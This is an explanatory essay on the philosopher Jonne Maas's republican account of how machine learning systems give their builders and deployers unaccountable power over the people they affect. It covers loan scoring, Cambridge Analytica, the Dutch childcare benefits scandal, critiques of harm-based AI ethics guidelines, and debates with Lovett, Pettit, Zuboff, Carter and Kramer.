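# Jonne Maas on machine learning, power relations and democratic control of AI

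## Jonne Maas's work and the idea of freedom as non-domination

Jonne Maas is a philosopher of technology who writes about the power that artificial intelligence gives to the people who build and deploy it. Banks, hospitals and public offices increasingly make decisions with the help of machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Anyone who asks for a loan or a benefit then depends on other people's choices about what the system should predict, which data it should learn from and how many mistakes are acceptable. Maas calls the people and organisations who make those choices the shapers of the system, and the people subject to its decisions the affected. Maas's central claim is that the affected lose freedom when they have no control over the shapers' power, even if every decision is in their favour.

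Maas took a first degree in Amsterdam, majoring in artificial intelligence, and then studied philosophy of technology at the University of Twente, according to *Jonne Maas MSc*, a staff page from their time as a doctoral candidate at TU Delft. Maas's master's thesis at Twente, *The Power of Tech Companies* (2020), argued that the technology giants dominate society without answering to it, and proposed that associations of citizens should take part in the companies' decisions. The same idea runs through all of Maas's later work. Maas began the doctoral work in November 2020 and defended the dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, on 8 January 2025. TU Delft's *Doctoral defence J.J.C. Maas* names Catholijn Jonker, Jeroen van den Hoven and Juan Durán as supervisors. The university's publication list, *J.J.C. Maas*, shows nothing later than the dissertation.

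Six papers make up the body of the dissertation. Maas wrote *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics* (2022) alone and *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (2022) with Herman Veluwenkamp, Marianna Capasso and Lavinia Marin. *Machine Learning and Power Relations*, also a solo paper, came out online in 2022 and in a journal issue in 2023. In 2024 Maas published *Beyond Participatory AI* with Aarón Moreno Inglés and *Making Sense of Digital Domination* alone. The sixth, a chapter with van den Hoven titled *Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed*, was still forthcoming when the dissertation appeared.

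Outside the dissertation, Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024) studied online tools that help voters choose a party or candidate. In *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, they gave the tools low scores on most of their requirements. They called for more openness about how subjective the advice is and the values behind it, and for a wider range of people to help design the tools.

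### Interference and domination

Modern arguments about political freedom often start from Isaiah Berlin's *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). Berlin distinguished negative freedom, or freedom from interference by other people, from positive freedom, which is self-mastery. On the negative view, also called freedom as non-interference, people make someone less free when they obstruct a choice, remove an option or attach a threat to it. Natural limits, such as being unable to jump ten metres into the air, do not make anyone less free in this sense. Berlin compared options to doors, and a person's negative freedom depends on how many are open and which ones.

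The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), and the historian Quentin Skinner revived republicanism, an older view with roots in ancient Athens and Rome that is unrelated to the American party. Their stock example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Under a strict negative definition of freedom, this slave is free. Neo-republicans consider this absurd, because the master may change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him. They therefore define freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free when no one holds uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power would go unused. Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of open doors. If someone can shut the doors without penalty, the person walking through them is not free, even when all the doors are open.

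A benevolent dictator raises the same problem for a whole country. He may govern gently and leave people alone, but the citizens have no way to hold him to it. A democratic government taxes, fines and sometimes imprisons its citizens, but under constraints they can invoke, such as public contestation and the separation of powers. The two ideas of freedom therefore differ, since there can be domination without interference and vice versa. Control also doesn't require constant intervention. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, compares it to riding a horse, where the rider can leave the reins alone while the horse goes the right way, provided that pulling them would work.

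Maas's own modern example comes from the war in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Elon Musk let Ukraine use the Starlink satellites of his company SpaceX. He later wanted to stop because of the cost, and the US government had to reach an agreement with him to keep the service running. In September 2023 it emerged that he had also refused to switch on coverage for a Ukrainian attack, because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in escalating the war. Maas is struck that this decision, even if defensible, was Musk's to make, which left a country under invasion dependent on one man's wishes.

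### When unequal power becomes domination

Many relationships are unequal without being objectionable. To identify the objectionable ones, Maas draws on the political theorist Frank Lovett. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has superior power over them and uses it arbitrarily.

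Lovett measures dependence by exit costs, meaning what a person would lose by leaving. Maas illustrates this with marriage in a patriarchal society. Two women may have equally intrusive husbands, but one thinks leaving is worth living as a spinster and the other does not, so the second depends more on her husband. This makes the measure subjective, which seems awkward for a theory meant to guide institutions, because people subject to the same power would be dependent to different degrees according to their opinions about leaving. Maas's later work partly avoids this problem by focusing on services that hardly anyone can leave.

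Superior power is the ability to change what another person would otherwise prefer to do, through coercion, persuasion or manipulation. A museum guard has this power over visitors. If a visitor touches a painting and the guard throws her out, he exercises power legitimately, since she knew the rule. If he throws her out for no reason, she can complain to the manager, who can correct the wrong by taking her side. Maas speaks of arbitrary power only when the manager does nothing. Lovett defines arbitrary power as power that is not externally constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned. By the logic of the kind master, though, if no manager would ever overrule the guard, his power is arbitrary even when he treats visitors well.

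Each of these conditions comes in degrees. Someone who leaves may lose almost nothing or be ruined, power may alter a person's course slightly or completely, and constraints vary in number and effectiveness. Even a guard who answers to no one dominates a museum visitor only slightly, because the visitor can leave and lose no more than an afternoon. A slave cannot leave, whether the master is kind or cruel. Both masters also have the same power over their slaves and face the same constraints, so neo-republicans do not consider the kind master's slave freer.

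The guard example also obscures a disagreement between Lovett and Pettit about what non-domination requires. Under Lovett's procedural test, known and effective rules are enough, whoever enforces them. Pettit also requires that power be forced to follow the interests of the people under it. Since those people are the ones who can say what their interests are, they must control that power themselves, directly or indirectly. A museum manager whom no visitor appointed might therefore meet Lovett's test but not Pettit's. Maas relies on Lovett's definition in the 2022 critique of AI ethics but sides with Pettit in the dissertation's last chapter. This change matters because a competent regulator could end domination under the procedural test by enforcing clear rules, whereas under Pettit's the public needs a say in what the rules are for.

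Lovett argues that domination is wrong even when nothing bad has happened, because it obstructs human flourishing, the development of a good life. Someone with arbitrary power can extract labour or goods from the people below him, leaving them less for projects of their own. Even if he takes nothing, they live with the threat and cannot plan. A wife who needs her husband's permission to see friends, for example, cannot promise to be there on Saturday. People under such power also have a second-class standing, since somebody else has the final say over their lives, and this can wear away their self-respect. A kind master removes only the first of these harms. The complaint about insecurity, however, seems strongest where people know that they are at someone's mercy. Many people whom an AI system sorts do not know it exists, so for them the case against domination has to rest mainly on standing.

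### Why change the meaning of freedom?

Liberal democracies have long understood freedom as non-interference. Maas argues that computers give us a reason to replace this idea, because a new technology can expose a defect in a concept that used to work well enough. In the 2022 paper with Veluwenkamp, Capasso and Marin, Maas treats the repair as conceptual engineering, the deliberate design and revision of concepts. The four philosophers borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the rival conceptions that make it precise. A conception can be coherent and still cause moral harm. For example, a definition of marriage that excludes same-sex couples may lead people to see those couples as inferior. The four therefore ask what a concept ought to do in a given setting and choose the conception that does it best. They apply this method to human control over self-driving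 cars, critical thinking in social media, and freedom, which was Maas's contribution.

The test case for freedom is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used the data of millions of Facebook users, without their knowledge, to profile voters. It removed no options and stopped no one from voting as they pleased, so an account of freedom that considers only removed options gives little reason to object, yet the public was outraged. The paper also discusses a 2021 comparison by Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who likened the power of the big platforms to a loaded gun on a table, which is unwise to leave there even though nobody has picked it up to shoot. The idea of freedom as non-domination captures that worry. Neo-republicans had developed the idea mainly for the relation between citizens and the state, and Maas applies it to companies and their users.

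The gun is the stronger of the two examples. Maas's later list of the forms of interference includes manipulation, so anyone who accepts it can condemn Cambridge Analytica's methods without giving up the idea of freedom as non-interference. The choice of function also makes the argument too easy. If the function of "freedom" here is to mark out an acceptable relation to the powerful, a relational conception will win almost automatically. A liberal can answer that freedom concerns what people can do unhindered, and that unchecked power deserves a different name, perhaps injustice or danger. The four authors grant that which conception serves the function better is a matter for normative debate, and their argument does not require freedom to mean non-domination in every context. In the dissertation, Maas goes further and calls for a general rethinking of freedom in the digital age.

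### The disagreement with Zuboff

Maas's criticism of Shoshana Zuboff shows more clearly how much the definition of freedom matters. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff described how Google, then Facebook and others, learned to profit from data about people's behaviour by predicting and steering what they do. Zuboff argues that this robs people of a "right to the future tense", the ability to picture a future and make it their own, and that the companies could do it because they had grown up in a lawless space. Maas accepts the conclusion but finds a "conceptual error" in the reasoning. Zuboff treats the loss of freedom as an effect of data capture and nudging, which uncontrolled power made possible. Maas holds that being unfree consists in living under uncontrolled power, so the loss of freedom is not a later effect of that power.

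Google's early years show the difference between freedom as non-interference and freedom as non-domination. According to Zuboff, the company first used its data to improve people's searches and only later to sell advertisements. If freedom is non-interference, the trouble began with the advertisements. Maas would date it earlier, when Google was still a kind master that could interfere with its users but did not. By Lovett's measure the domination was presumably mild, since a user who disliked Google could go to another search engine. Someone who objects to the interference will try to forbid it, for instance by restricting data collection, while Maas wants the public to control whoever can interfere. Maas also thinks that Zuboff partly agrees. Zuboff's "right to the future tense" is a right to make one's own future, which the wife waiting for permission cannot do, so it already expresses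 a republican worry in the vocabulary of a different theory.

Maas began their doctorate thinking that the danger lay in the technical limits of AI systems, but came to put more weight on the lawless space. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, universities had to rethink their examinations quickly, and some brought in detection software that flagged innocent students as plagiarists. Maas saw this as a sign that society was exposed to whatever a company chose to release, and began to think the problem was innovation beyond public control.

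Others have applied the republican idea to digital technology. Uğur Aytaç has written on social media and citizenship, and James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad on gig workers under algorithmic management. More recently, *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a republican case against the unaccountable influence of advertising and social media algorithms. Maas focuses on what they call core AI systems, the ones used in healthcare, the courts and public administration. A person can manage without Facebook, but not without the hospital or the benefits office. Exit costs there are close to their maximum for everyone, including people who benefit from the system. Dependence is therefore the easy condition to establish. It is harder to show who holds superior power, and whether anyone controls them, when software produces the decision.

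## How machine learning gives some people power over others

Maas (2022) argues in *Machine learning and power relations* that people hold power even when software produces a decision that nobody seems to have made, and that they do not have to answer for this power. The argument has five steps.

1. A person is dominated when she is subject to power that is both superior and unaccountable.
2. If one person needs another's action to reach a goal, the second has power over the first.
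3. The affected need a favourable output from the system to reach their goals, and the shapers decide how the system works. The shapers therefore have power over the affected.
4. Machine learning systems are opaque and learn from data, so it is often unclear who should answer for an output and on what grounds. The shapers' power is therefore, to some extent, unaccountable.
5. The shapers therefore dominate the affected, or could come to do so.

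### The bank and the applicant

Maas illustrates the argument with a bank that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. The system compares each new application with earlier successful and unsuccessful ones. Managers commission it, other people make the value judgements and set the acceptable error rate, and programmers write the code. These people and the bank, as deployer, are the shapers. The applicant is the affected person, whom Maas calls the "end-user". The system also affects the bank, but the bank is not its target, so Maas does not count it as an end-user. A refusal may also indirectly harm the applicant's family.

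The second premise comes from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. Someone may lack the skill, resources or opportunity to take the action that would achieve her goal. If somebody else can take it, she depends on them, and they have the power to let her reach the goal or not. In the loan case, the applicant cannot approve her own application, so the bank has power over her without needing to change anyone's beliefs. *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, a formal treatment of these ideas, separates such dependence-based power from the power to persuade, which works by changing what people believe.

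The formula fits the bank better than the developers, since developers don't approve applicants. For the developers to have power over the applicant, the action must be something else, such as building a system that assesses her fairly. Maas does say that the people affected by a system depend on those who shape it to respect their needs and rights in the design. But Maas also concedes in a footnote that the shapers' power works only through the system, which weakens the claim that the shapers wield it.

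Castelfranchi's definition establishes only that one party has power over another, whereas the first premise requires superior power. Banks need borrowers, so by the same definition borrowers have some power over banks. The bank's power is greater because losing one customer hardly affects it, while being refused a loan may leave the customer without a house. Castelfranchi (2015) argues in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions* that power relations drift towards inequality on their own. That would support Maas's argument in general, but the imbalance in the loan case is clear without it.

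In line with Lovett's conditions, Maas treats the bank's domination of the applicant as a matter of degree. The applicant depends on the bank more if it is the only one available than if she could try others. A refusal is a nuisance if she just wants some spare cash in her account, but it can change her life if she needs the money to support her family or buy a home. If the bank has made one person responsible for all the system's output, she at least has someone to hold to account, legally if not morally.

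However, an applicant can have less choice and control than the number of banks and the named officer suggest. Five banks that buy the same scoring software will probably refuse the same people, so the applicant effectively has one option. If the officer who signs every decision cannot reverse any of them, the applicant can blame the officer but has no control over the outcome.

Maas concludes that there is a "potential for domination", which is an odd phrase in a republican argument because republicans already define domination by what someone could do to you. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about degree. On this reading, opaque systems create some superior power and some lack of accountability wherever they are used, and local facts, such as the number of banks, determine how serious the resulting domination is.

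### Whose power is it?

Maas argues that the people who shape a machine learning system hold power collectively, and that it is a mistake to consider one of them in isolation. Each person's influence seems negligible because so many people work on the system. Credit-scoring software, for example, often includes open-source code by people the bank has never employed. But the same programmers can be described as individuals, as a team or as part of the organisation they work for, and the organisation's influence is not negligible.

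This reply works for the bank, which can adopt a lending policy and act on it, but it is less convincing for the shapers as a whole. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and an open-source contributor and a bank manager have no common plan. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) uses Pettit's condition against arguments like Maas's. In the dissertation, Maas narrows the group. Workers who label training data or extract the minerals for chips help to make AI possible, but Maas does not think they dominate anyone, because they have no meaningful say in whether a system is built or used. By that test, most programmers should be excluded too, since few of them could stop the bank from using the system. The remaining claim, about organisations and the people who run them, is narrower than the one in the article and easier to defend.

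### What the software adds

The first three premises can all be true without a computer. In 1960, a loan applicant needed the approval of a bank's loan officer, who could turn her away because he disliked her accent. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI adds any coercion of its own, and so far the loan example gives no reason to disagree with him.

Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that automation can make people freer. They are mainly concerned with government officials' discretion in applying the law, but they also use a loan system as an example. Software has no will, so on Pettit's account it cannot dominate anybody. It also applies the same rules to every case, so people don't have to flatter it or depend on its mood. One might object that software merely passes on the will of the people who commissioned it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that criteria fixed in advance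 are still better than an official deciding each case, because people can find out how the criteria apply to them and plan accordingly.

They don't think this is enough for a bank. They agree that the algorithm would "simply transmit the will of its creators" when the public has no influence over the bank's officials, customers cannot contest decisions, and the reasons behind those decisions are not ones that everyone could accept. *Digital Domination* therefore treats their position as complementary to the case against unaccountable algorithms, and the two sides do largely agree about private banks.

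The remaining disagreement is about the nature of automation. The benefits Sparks and Jayaram describe depend on rules that people can know beforehand. People can realistically know the rules of a scorecard that awards points for income and deducts them for missed payments. But a system that infers its own criteria from thousands of past cases may not have criteria that anyone could publish, and those it uses may change when the bank retrains it on new cases. If machine learning makes the applicant worse off than she was with the loan officer, the reason must lie in the fourth premise.

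### Can anyone answer for the output?

If most past applications to a bank from one postcode failed, the system learns to reject new ones from there. If the bank then feeds those rejections back into the system as data, the pattern reinforces itself. An applicant's result therefore depends on what happened to her neighbours. Maas does not regard this as unjust in itself, since a republican could accept it if the applicant had an effective way to hold someone to account. But learning makes the system's behaviour depend less directly on what the developers did, and opacity makes the connection hard to trace. Maas worries about the faults that nobody finds. Developers do find some, and Google was able to respond when its software classified people as gorillas, as Amazon was able to abandon a sexist recruitment tool.

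Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines them as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much, intuitively, somebody ought to bear. On this definition, a better theory of responsibility might close the gap without any change to the technology.

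Kiener offers such a theory in *AI and Responsibility*, starting from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug and walk away. He owes the parents an answer because he caused the harm and drivers have a duty to guard against harm of that kind. If an autonomous lorry has the accident instead, many people meet both conditions, including the engineers and the team that tested the vehicle. In Kiener's view, the difficulty is how to deal with so many responsible people. Answering for the harm does not require a detailed account of how the machine works. Sometimes it is enough to acknowledge one's part in the harm and show that one took care.

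By this reasoning, the bank must answer to an applicant it has wrongly refused, even if no one can say why her score was low. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody is responsible, but a weaker one to the claim that the bank's power is unaccountable, because the applicant might receive a sincere answer and still have no loan and no way to get the decision changed. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) denies that AI creates a gap in blame but accepts that it creates one in accountability. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Maas's former co-author Herman Veluwenkamp calls the existing concept defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Maas's argument does not require a gap in blame, only a lack of control.

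Some of this lack may be due to opacity. Maas cites an argument by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that complete transparency is unattainable, because each explanation of a system contains elements that need explaining in turn. Researchers can now work out what some parts of a large model do, but they are still far from being able to tell an applicant why the bank refused her.

In the 2024 conference version of *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better but are no freer. This is a strong point, but it counts against the 2022 argument as much as it helps Maas. If transparency would not end the domination, opacity cannot be its only cause. A law could require the bank to reconsider every contested refusal even if nobody understood the model, and a bank whose scorecard was easy to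 understand could still ignore every complaint. Opacity makes unaccountable power harder to detect and challenge, but whether power is accountable depends mostly on institutions.

### Who is dominated, by whom and when?

The dissertation's last chapter, which is the full version of *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, turns from individual systems to the society around them. Maas considers three readings of digital domination, starting with an "interactional" one. On this reading, someone dominates you if they can arbitrarily interfere with your basic liberties, meaning the choices you need in order to live as an equal in your society. Maas defines interference broadly, to include withholding the means to a goal when one could have provided them. Without that clause, it would be hard to describe refusing someone a loan or a benefit as interference. A defender of freedom as non-interference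 would probably reject the clause, but withholding can have serious consequences. One American system for predicting who needed extra health care consistently scored Black patients too low, and someone who goes without treatment may then be unable to work.

The interactional reading doesn't say where domination stops. Dorothea Gädeke raised this problem with the example of a mugger in a park. He could rob anyone there, so it is unclear whether he dominates every visitor, and whether he does so from the moment he walks in. Gädeke answers that he does not dominate a man whom the police would take seriously, but does dominate a woman in a sexist society where they would dismiss her complaint, because the robbery expresses her inferior standing. Closing the park at night would prevent muggings but leave that standing unchanged. Gädeke calls the woman's lasting condition systemic domination, and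 uses the term interpersonal domination for when a particular person exploits it.

Applied to AI, this suggests a "marginalised" reading, on which only members of groups that society already oppresses are dominated. AI then worsens an existing wrong without adding a new one. Maas rejects this reading because AI can upset anyone's life, as teachers and scriptwriters discovered after the release of ChatGPT. The example is weak because upheaval in a profession doesn't in itself amount to arbitrary power over its members' basic liberties. And if domination comes in degrees, AI could dominate everyone somewhat and marginalised people much more. Maas also objects that, on this reading, nothing about digital domination is specifically digital, but they admit that the same is true of the structure behind their own preferred reading.

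Maas prefers a "socio-economic" reading, which traces domination to the freedom to innovate. Companies, especially in the United States, may generally release a new product unless someone can show that it breaks a law or endangers others unreasonably. This is very hard to show with AI. Nobody at Facebook's founding could have foreseen that its recommendations might one day contribute to genocide in Myanmar. Discrimination by software often shows up only in statistics, so an individual cannot tell whether she was harmed by bias or by an unlucky error. Regulation also comes late, and the innovators decide in the meantime. Maas concludes that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated by "potential successful innovators". The domination is interpersonal while people are subject to a new and unregulated system, and systemic the rest of the time, because the next such system may affect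 them.

This accounts for people whom the marginalised reading leaves out, but it makes the dominator very vague, since a potential innovator may be someone who has not yet founded a company. Lovett imagines an island whose slave masters repent and sail away, and holds that the people left behind are no longer dominated, even if they still suffer badly. If Lovett is right, a social order that might produce a master is dangerous but does not itself dominate anyone.

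### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Maas's test case is a system that the Dutch tax authority used in decisions about childcare benefits. It was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks, and the scandal became known as an "unprecedented injustice". Maas supposes for the sake of argument that the system allocated benefits automatically, but it actually assisted officials. It is therefore unclear from this case how much of the wrong was due to software and how much to officials' discretion, which worries Sparks and Jayaram.

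A Dutch parent whom the system never flagged and whose money always arrived could still have been dominated, though not on the marginalised reading. She needed the benefit, and if the authority could change its signs of fraud without her being able to discover or contest it, she was in the position of the kind master's slave. Her nationality made trouble unlikely, but republicans don't measure freedom by the odds of interference. Gädeke's point about the police still applies, though. If officials would have listened to her complaint and dismissed an immigrant's, she had a form of control that the immigrant lacked, so the immigrant was more severely dominated than she was.

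It is much harder to count people without children among those dominated, since they lost nothing by having no claim to the benefit. Maas admits that it seems too broad to say that such a system dominates everyone who might one day need it, and relies on the idea of systemic domination to include them. But a public authority held the power in this case, and existing rules applied to it. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the system. The state was not adequately controlled, and the freedom to innovate explains little of that failure. An interactional reading that allows for degrees of domination fits the case better than the reading Maas prefers.

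In *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, Bernd Hoeksema (2025) argues that digital platforms hold arbitrary power over their users, both directly and by shaping the social, economic and technological structures of the digital world. A platform grows more valuable as more people join it, so a few companies come to own infrastructure that everyone else needs, including governments. During the pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on technology from Google and Apple. In Maas's account, the economic order produces those who dominate. Hoeksema's account is also structural, but the dominating companies help build that order, so one can name them and ask who controls them. Hoeksema says less about cases such as a tax office that misuses its own system, but does identify a dependence that Maas's loan example leaves out. A bank or public body that shapes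 one system may itself be subject to the power of the company whose infrastructure it runs on.

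## Why preventing harm is not enough to make AI legitimate

Most ethical guidelines for AI say that people who hold power through it should not harm anyone. In *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics*, Maas objects that this leaves their power unchanged. A bank can remove the bias from its scoring system this year and reintroduce it next year without giving applicants a say in either decision.

Maas traces the guidelines' approach to John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. Maas treats this principle as an application of freedom as non-interference. Anyone who follows it will try to find and stop harmful acts, but may never ask who has the power to commit them or whom that person answers to.

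### What the guidelines contain

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents in which companies, governments and other bodies set out principles for ethical AI. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, and Maas argues that all five aim to prevent or reduce harm.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Maas's link to harm | What else some documents include |
|---|---|---|---|
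| Transparency | 73 | Reduces harm | Dialogue, participation, democracy |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Prevents bias | Appeal, redress, remedy |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Rules out harm directly | Security, risk management |
| Responsibility | 60 | Deals with potential harm | Legal liability, whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | Protects against data breaches | Freedom, trust |

The review supports part of the claim. Avoiding harm appears in 60 documents and doing good in 41, and Jobin and colleagues conclude that preventing harm takes precedence. But a right to appeal is a check on power, which is what republicans want, and it is overlooked if justice means only the absence of bias. Freedom and autonomy appear in 34 documents. Some of these mention self-determination by democratic means, and one includes a demand for freedom from technological experimentation.

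Other figures in the same review support Maas's argument more strongly. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents, more than any other kind of body, and 24 documents address only the issuer's own members, employees or similar groups. A company that writes rules for its own staff can also rewrite them, so its guidelines resemble a kind master's promise, whatever principles they contain. Maas makes a similar point about enforcement, using the example of Volkswagen, whose software cheated in emissions tests until the scandal broke in 2015. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) also cites Thilo Hagendorff, who evaluated 22 guidelines and found that they overlooked political abuses such as election fraud and automated propaganda.

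In the dissertation, Maas limits the article's criticism to the "first wave" of AI ethics, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's label for work that tries to improve existing systems. Researchers in the second wave already ask who decides whether a system should exist. Maas also narrows the claim by acknowledging that scholars disagree about Mill, and that Nadia Urbinati reads the harm principle as covering arbitrary power.

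Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) gives some support to Urbinati's reading. Mill grants that a household may be happy under a good man's absolute rule, but replies that laws have to be made with bad men in mind. This is close to the republican argument about the kind master, except that Mill's reason is the risk of cruelty. Maas draws the same distinction, saying that Mill opposes slavery because the slave may come to harm, while republicans oppose it because the slave is not the master's equal. But Mill's book also opens with a demand for perfect equality between the sexes, with no power on one side, so Maas's contrast fits the harm principle better than it fits Mill's views as a whole.

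### Cambridge Analytica

Maas's main case is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to profile voters and showed slanted advertisements to those who were undecided. Most critics complained about privacy and the distortion of elections. Maas adds that the people it targeted could not hold anyone to account, for three reasons.

Facebook had something close to a monopoly, so users could not easily punish the company by leaving. They also did not know what was happening and could not object to it. Automated targeting hid the campaign from public view. Canvassers used to knock on doors in a neighbourhood, where residents could send them away or protest against a poster that everyone on the street could see. A targeted advertisement reaches one person, who cannot tell what anyone else is seeing.

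Maas also thinks that fines do little, because they leave the monopoly intact. This argument conflates two of Lovett's conditions for domination, dependence and arbitrary power. The US Federal Trade Commission's five-billion-dollar fine against Facebook in 2019 did not reduce users' dependence on the company, but a large enough penalty can make its power less arbitrary. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt after the scandal while Facebook stayed in business, which fits Maas's view that the domination was mainly Facebook's.

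One objection is that no hard evidence shows the advertisements changed anyone's vote. Maas replies that someone who shoots at a person and misses has still committed a crime, and that the firm should never have been able to pull the trigger. This reply works if the question is whether the firm did wrong, but it is weaker if the question is whether the firm dominated voters, because domination requires an ability to interfere. If the targeting could not have changed votes, it gave the firm no power over voters' choices. In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner reported that the firm's methods relied mostly on commonly available technology, and that it had done no work on the Brexit referendum beyond initial enquiries. A republican therefore needs evidence about what such tools can do, even without evidence about what they did in 2016.

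Facebook's power is easier to establish, because the company decides what billions of people see. *Digital Domination* argues that the danger lies in this lasting ability, which lets technology executives and foreign parties influence a country's elections.

The other objection is that users were free to leave Facebook. Maas answers with the example of a society in which men can abuse women with impunity, so women stay at home. They may be safe there, but they should be able to stay in by choice rather than out of fear. Likewise, people should be able to give up Facebook because they don't care for it, not because they need to protect themselves. The principle is sound, though never leaving the house is a far greater sacrifice than leaving a social network, and Maas later grants that people can function reasonably well without Facebook. A stronger answer would have been that leaving does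 not remove a user from the political effects of Facebook's power, because she still has to live under whatever government the targeted voters elect.

### Is non-domination a workable ideal?

Political philosophers have raised two objections to the ideal itself. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom as non-interference, properly understood, already covers the case of the kind master. They measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. A slave may be able to speak his mind today or walk into town tomorrow, but if speaking his mind would lead the master to lock him up, he cannot do both, so he is less free even before anyone touches him. Since future interference is rarely certain, they weight it by its probability, so the slave of a kind master loses freedom to the extent that the master is likely to change his mind.

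Kramer accepts that one person's power over others does not make them unfree when the probability that he will use it is practically zero. He imagines a gentle giant who could rule his whole community but has no interest in power and keeps to himself. Kramer finds it implausible that the giant's neighbours are unfree.

This is a serious problem for the 2022 article, in which Maas dismisses the guidelines' concern for autonomy partly because it requires actual interference. Carter and Kramer's version of non-interference does not require it. Pettit's best-known reply is that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since a flattered master is less likely to interfere. Carter and Kramer answer that having to flatter his master also limits the slave's freedom, because he still cannot go about his business without doing so. Republicans can then reply that freedom does not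 depend on the odds of interference, but people who do not already share that view have little reason to accept it here.

Suppose a bank has treated every applicant fairly for ten years and has good commercial reasons to continue. Carter and Kramer would say its applicants have lost almost no freedom, while Maas would say they are still at the bank's mercy. Carter and Kramer's answer would be hard to fault if everyone knew the risk was tiny. But applicants cannot estimate how likely an opaque system is to start treating them unfairly after its next update, and the people best placed to do so work for the bank. Control over the bank's power protects applicants even if nobody estimates the risk correctly. That is a good reason to build institutions around non-domination, even for someone who thinks Carter and Kramer are right about what freedom is.

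The second objection, which Thomas Simpson makes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), is that nobody could ever be free from domination. The law may protect a person from each of her neighbours, but enough of them acting together could overpower both her and the police. Anyone strong enough to stop that coalition would be a new threat. Niko Kolodny raises a similar problem and concludes that people really object to being placed beneath someone else, which he distinguishes from a loss of freedom.

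Republicans have two replies. The first is Pettit's condition that only an agent can dominate. A crowd that might one day organise itself is not yet an agent, so it dominates no one. The second is that domination comes in degrees, and an ideal can guide reform even if no society fully achieves it. By Pettit's own modest standard, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

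Maas can use the second reply, but the first is harder to use because Maas counts "potential successful innovators" among those who dominate. If people who might one day gain power already dominate everyone, so do Simpson's possible coalitions, and the ideal becomes unattainable. Maas would do better to drop the potential innovators and consider only organisations that exist. Kolodny's conclusion would weaken Maas's argument less than it first seems. The complaint on behalf of people who do not know that a system is sorting them already rested on their standing, so Maas could keep it without claiming that they lose freedom.

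### Where a system's authority comes from

Even a system that harms nobody needs some claim to people's obedience. Maas and Jeroen van den Hoven address this requirement in *Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed*, a chapter in *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines* (Noorman and Verdicchio, eds., 2025). The chapter builds on the work of the philosopher John Searle, who asked how a piece of paper can become money. He answered that people accept the power of certain institutions, such as a central bank, to give it that status. The money then carries rights and duties, including a shopkeeper's duty to give change, which Searle calls deontic powers.

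Maas and van den Hoven use the example of a railway timetable. Two sheets of paper list the same trains at the same times, but British Rail issued only one of them. That sheet is the official timetable, so people have reason to rely on it and pass on its information. Its authority comes from the railway, not from what is printed on it, and the railway's own authority comes from somewhere else. The chain must have a beginning, just as people who each borrow from the next cannot get rich unless somebody has money to lend. The two philosophers call this traceable origin the system's deontic provenance.

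A passenger who only wants to catch a train can use either sheet. For her, the official stamp is only evidence that the times are right. The stamp matters more when the train leaves early, because she can take the official timetable to the railway and demand an answer, while nobody has to answer for the copy.

Explaining how a model works cannot give anyone this kind of authority. Suppose a tax office and an amateur at home run identical copies of a fraud-detection model. Any explanation of one copy also applies to the other, but only the tax office may use its copy to open an investigation. Running the model again or making it more accurate would not give the amateur that right. Maas and van den Hoven accept that accuracy can be a reason to trust an output, but deny that it can show who had the right to put the system in charge.

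In *Not a black box, but an empty one*, a talk from June 2023, Maas, Durán and van den Hoven described legitimacy as a system's "right to be around". They compared John, who is a teacher, with Joe, who is not, to show that it matters how John got his authority. AI systems also have authority in practice, because people think of them as objective and build them into decisions. The box was "empty" because developers had released these systems with little or no regulation behind them. The designers' value judgements had also become fixed in the software.

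In the chapter, Maas and van den Hoven also criticize what they call political naivete, which is trying to make a system ethical without regard to the society around it. For example, software that breaks up echo chambers achieves little in a country where the state censors the internet. They also borrow a satire by Os Keyes and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm selects lonely old people to be turned into food and its designers make it accountable by giving each person ten seconds to object. Subtler forms of naivete are choosing one statistical definition of fairness and forgetting the others, or asking people what they want without asking what shaped their wishes. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) similarly criticizes policymakers for their tendency to deny that AI governance is political and take a "technocratic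 shortcut".

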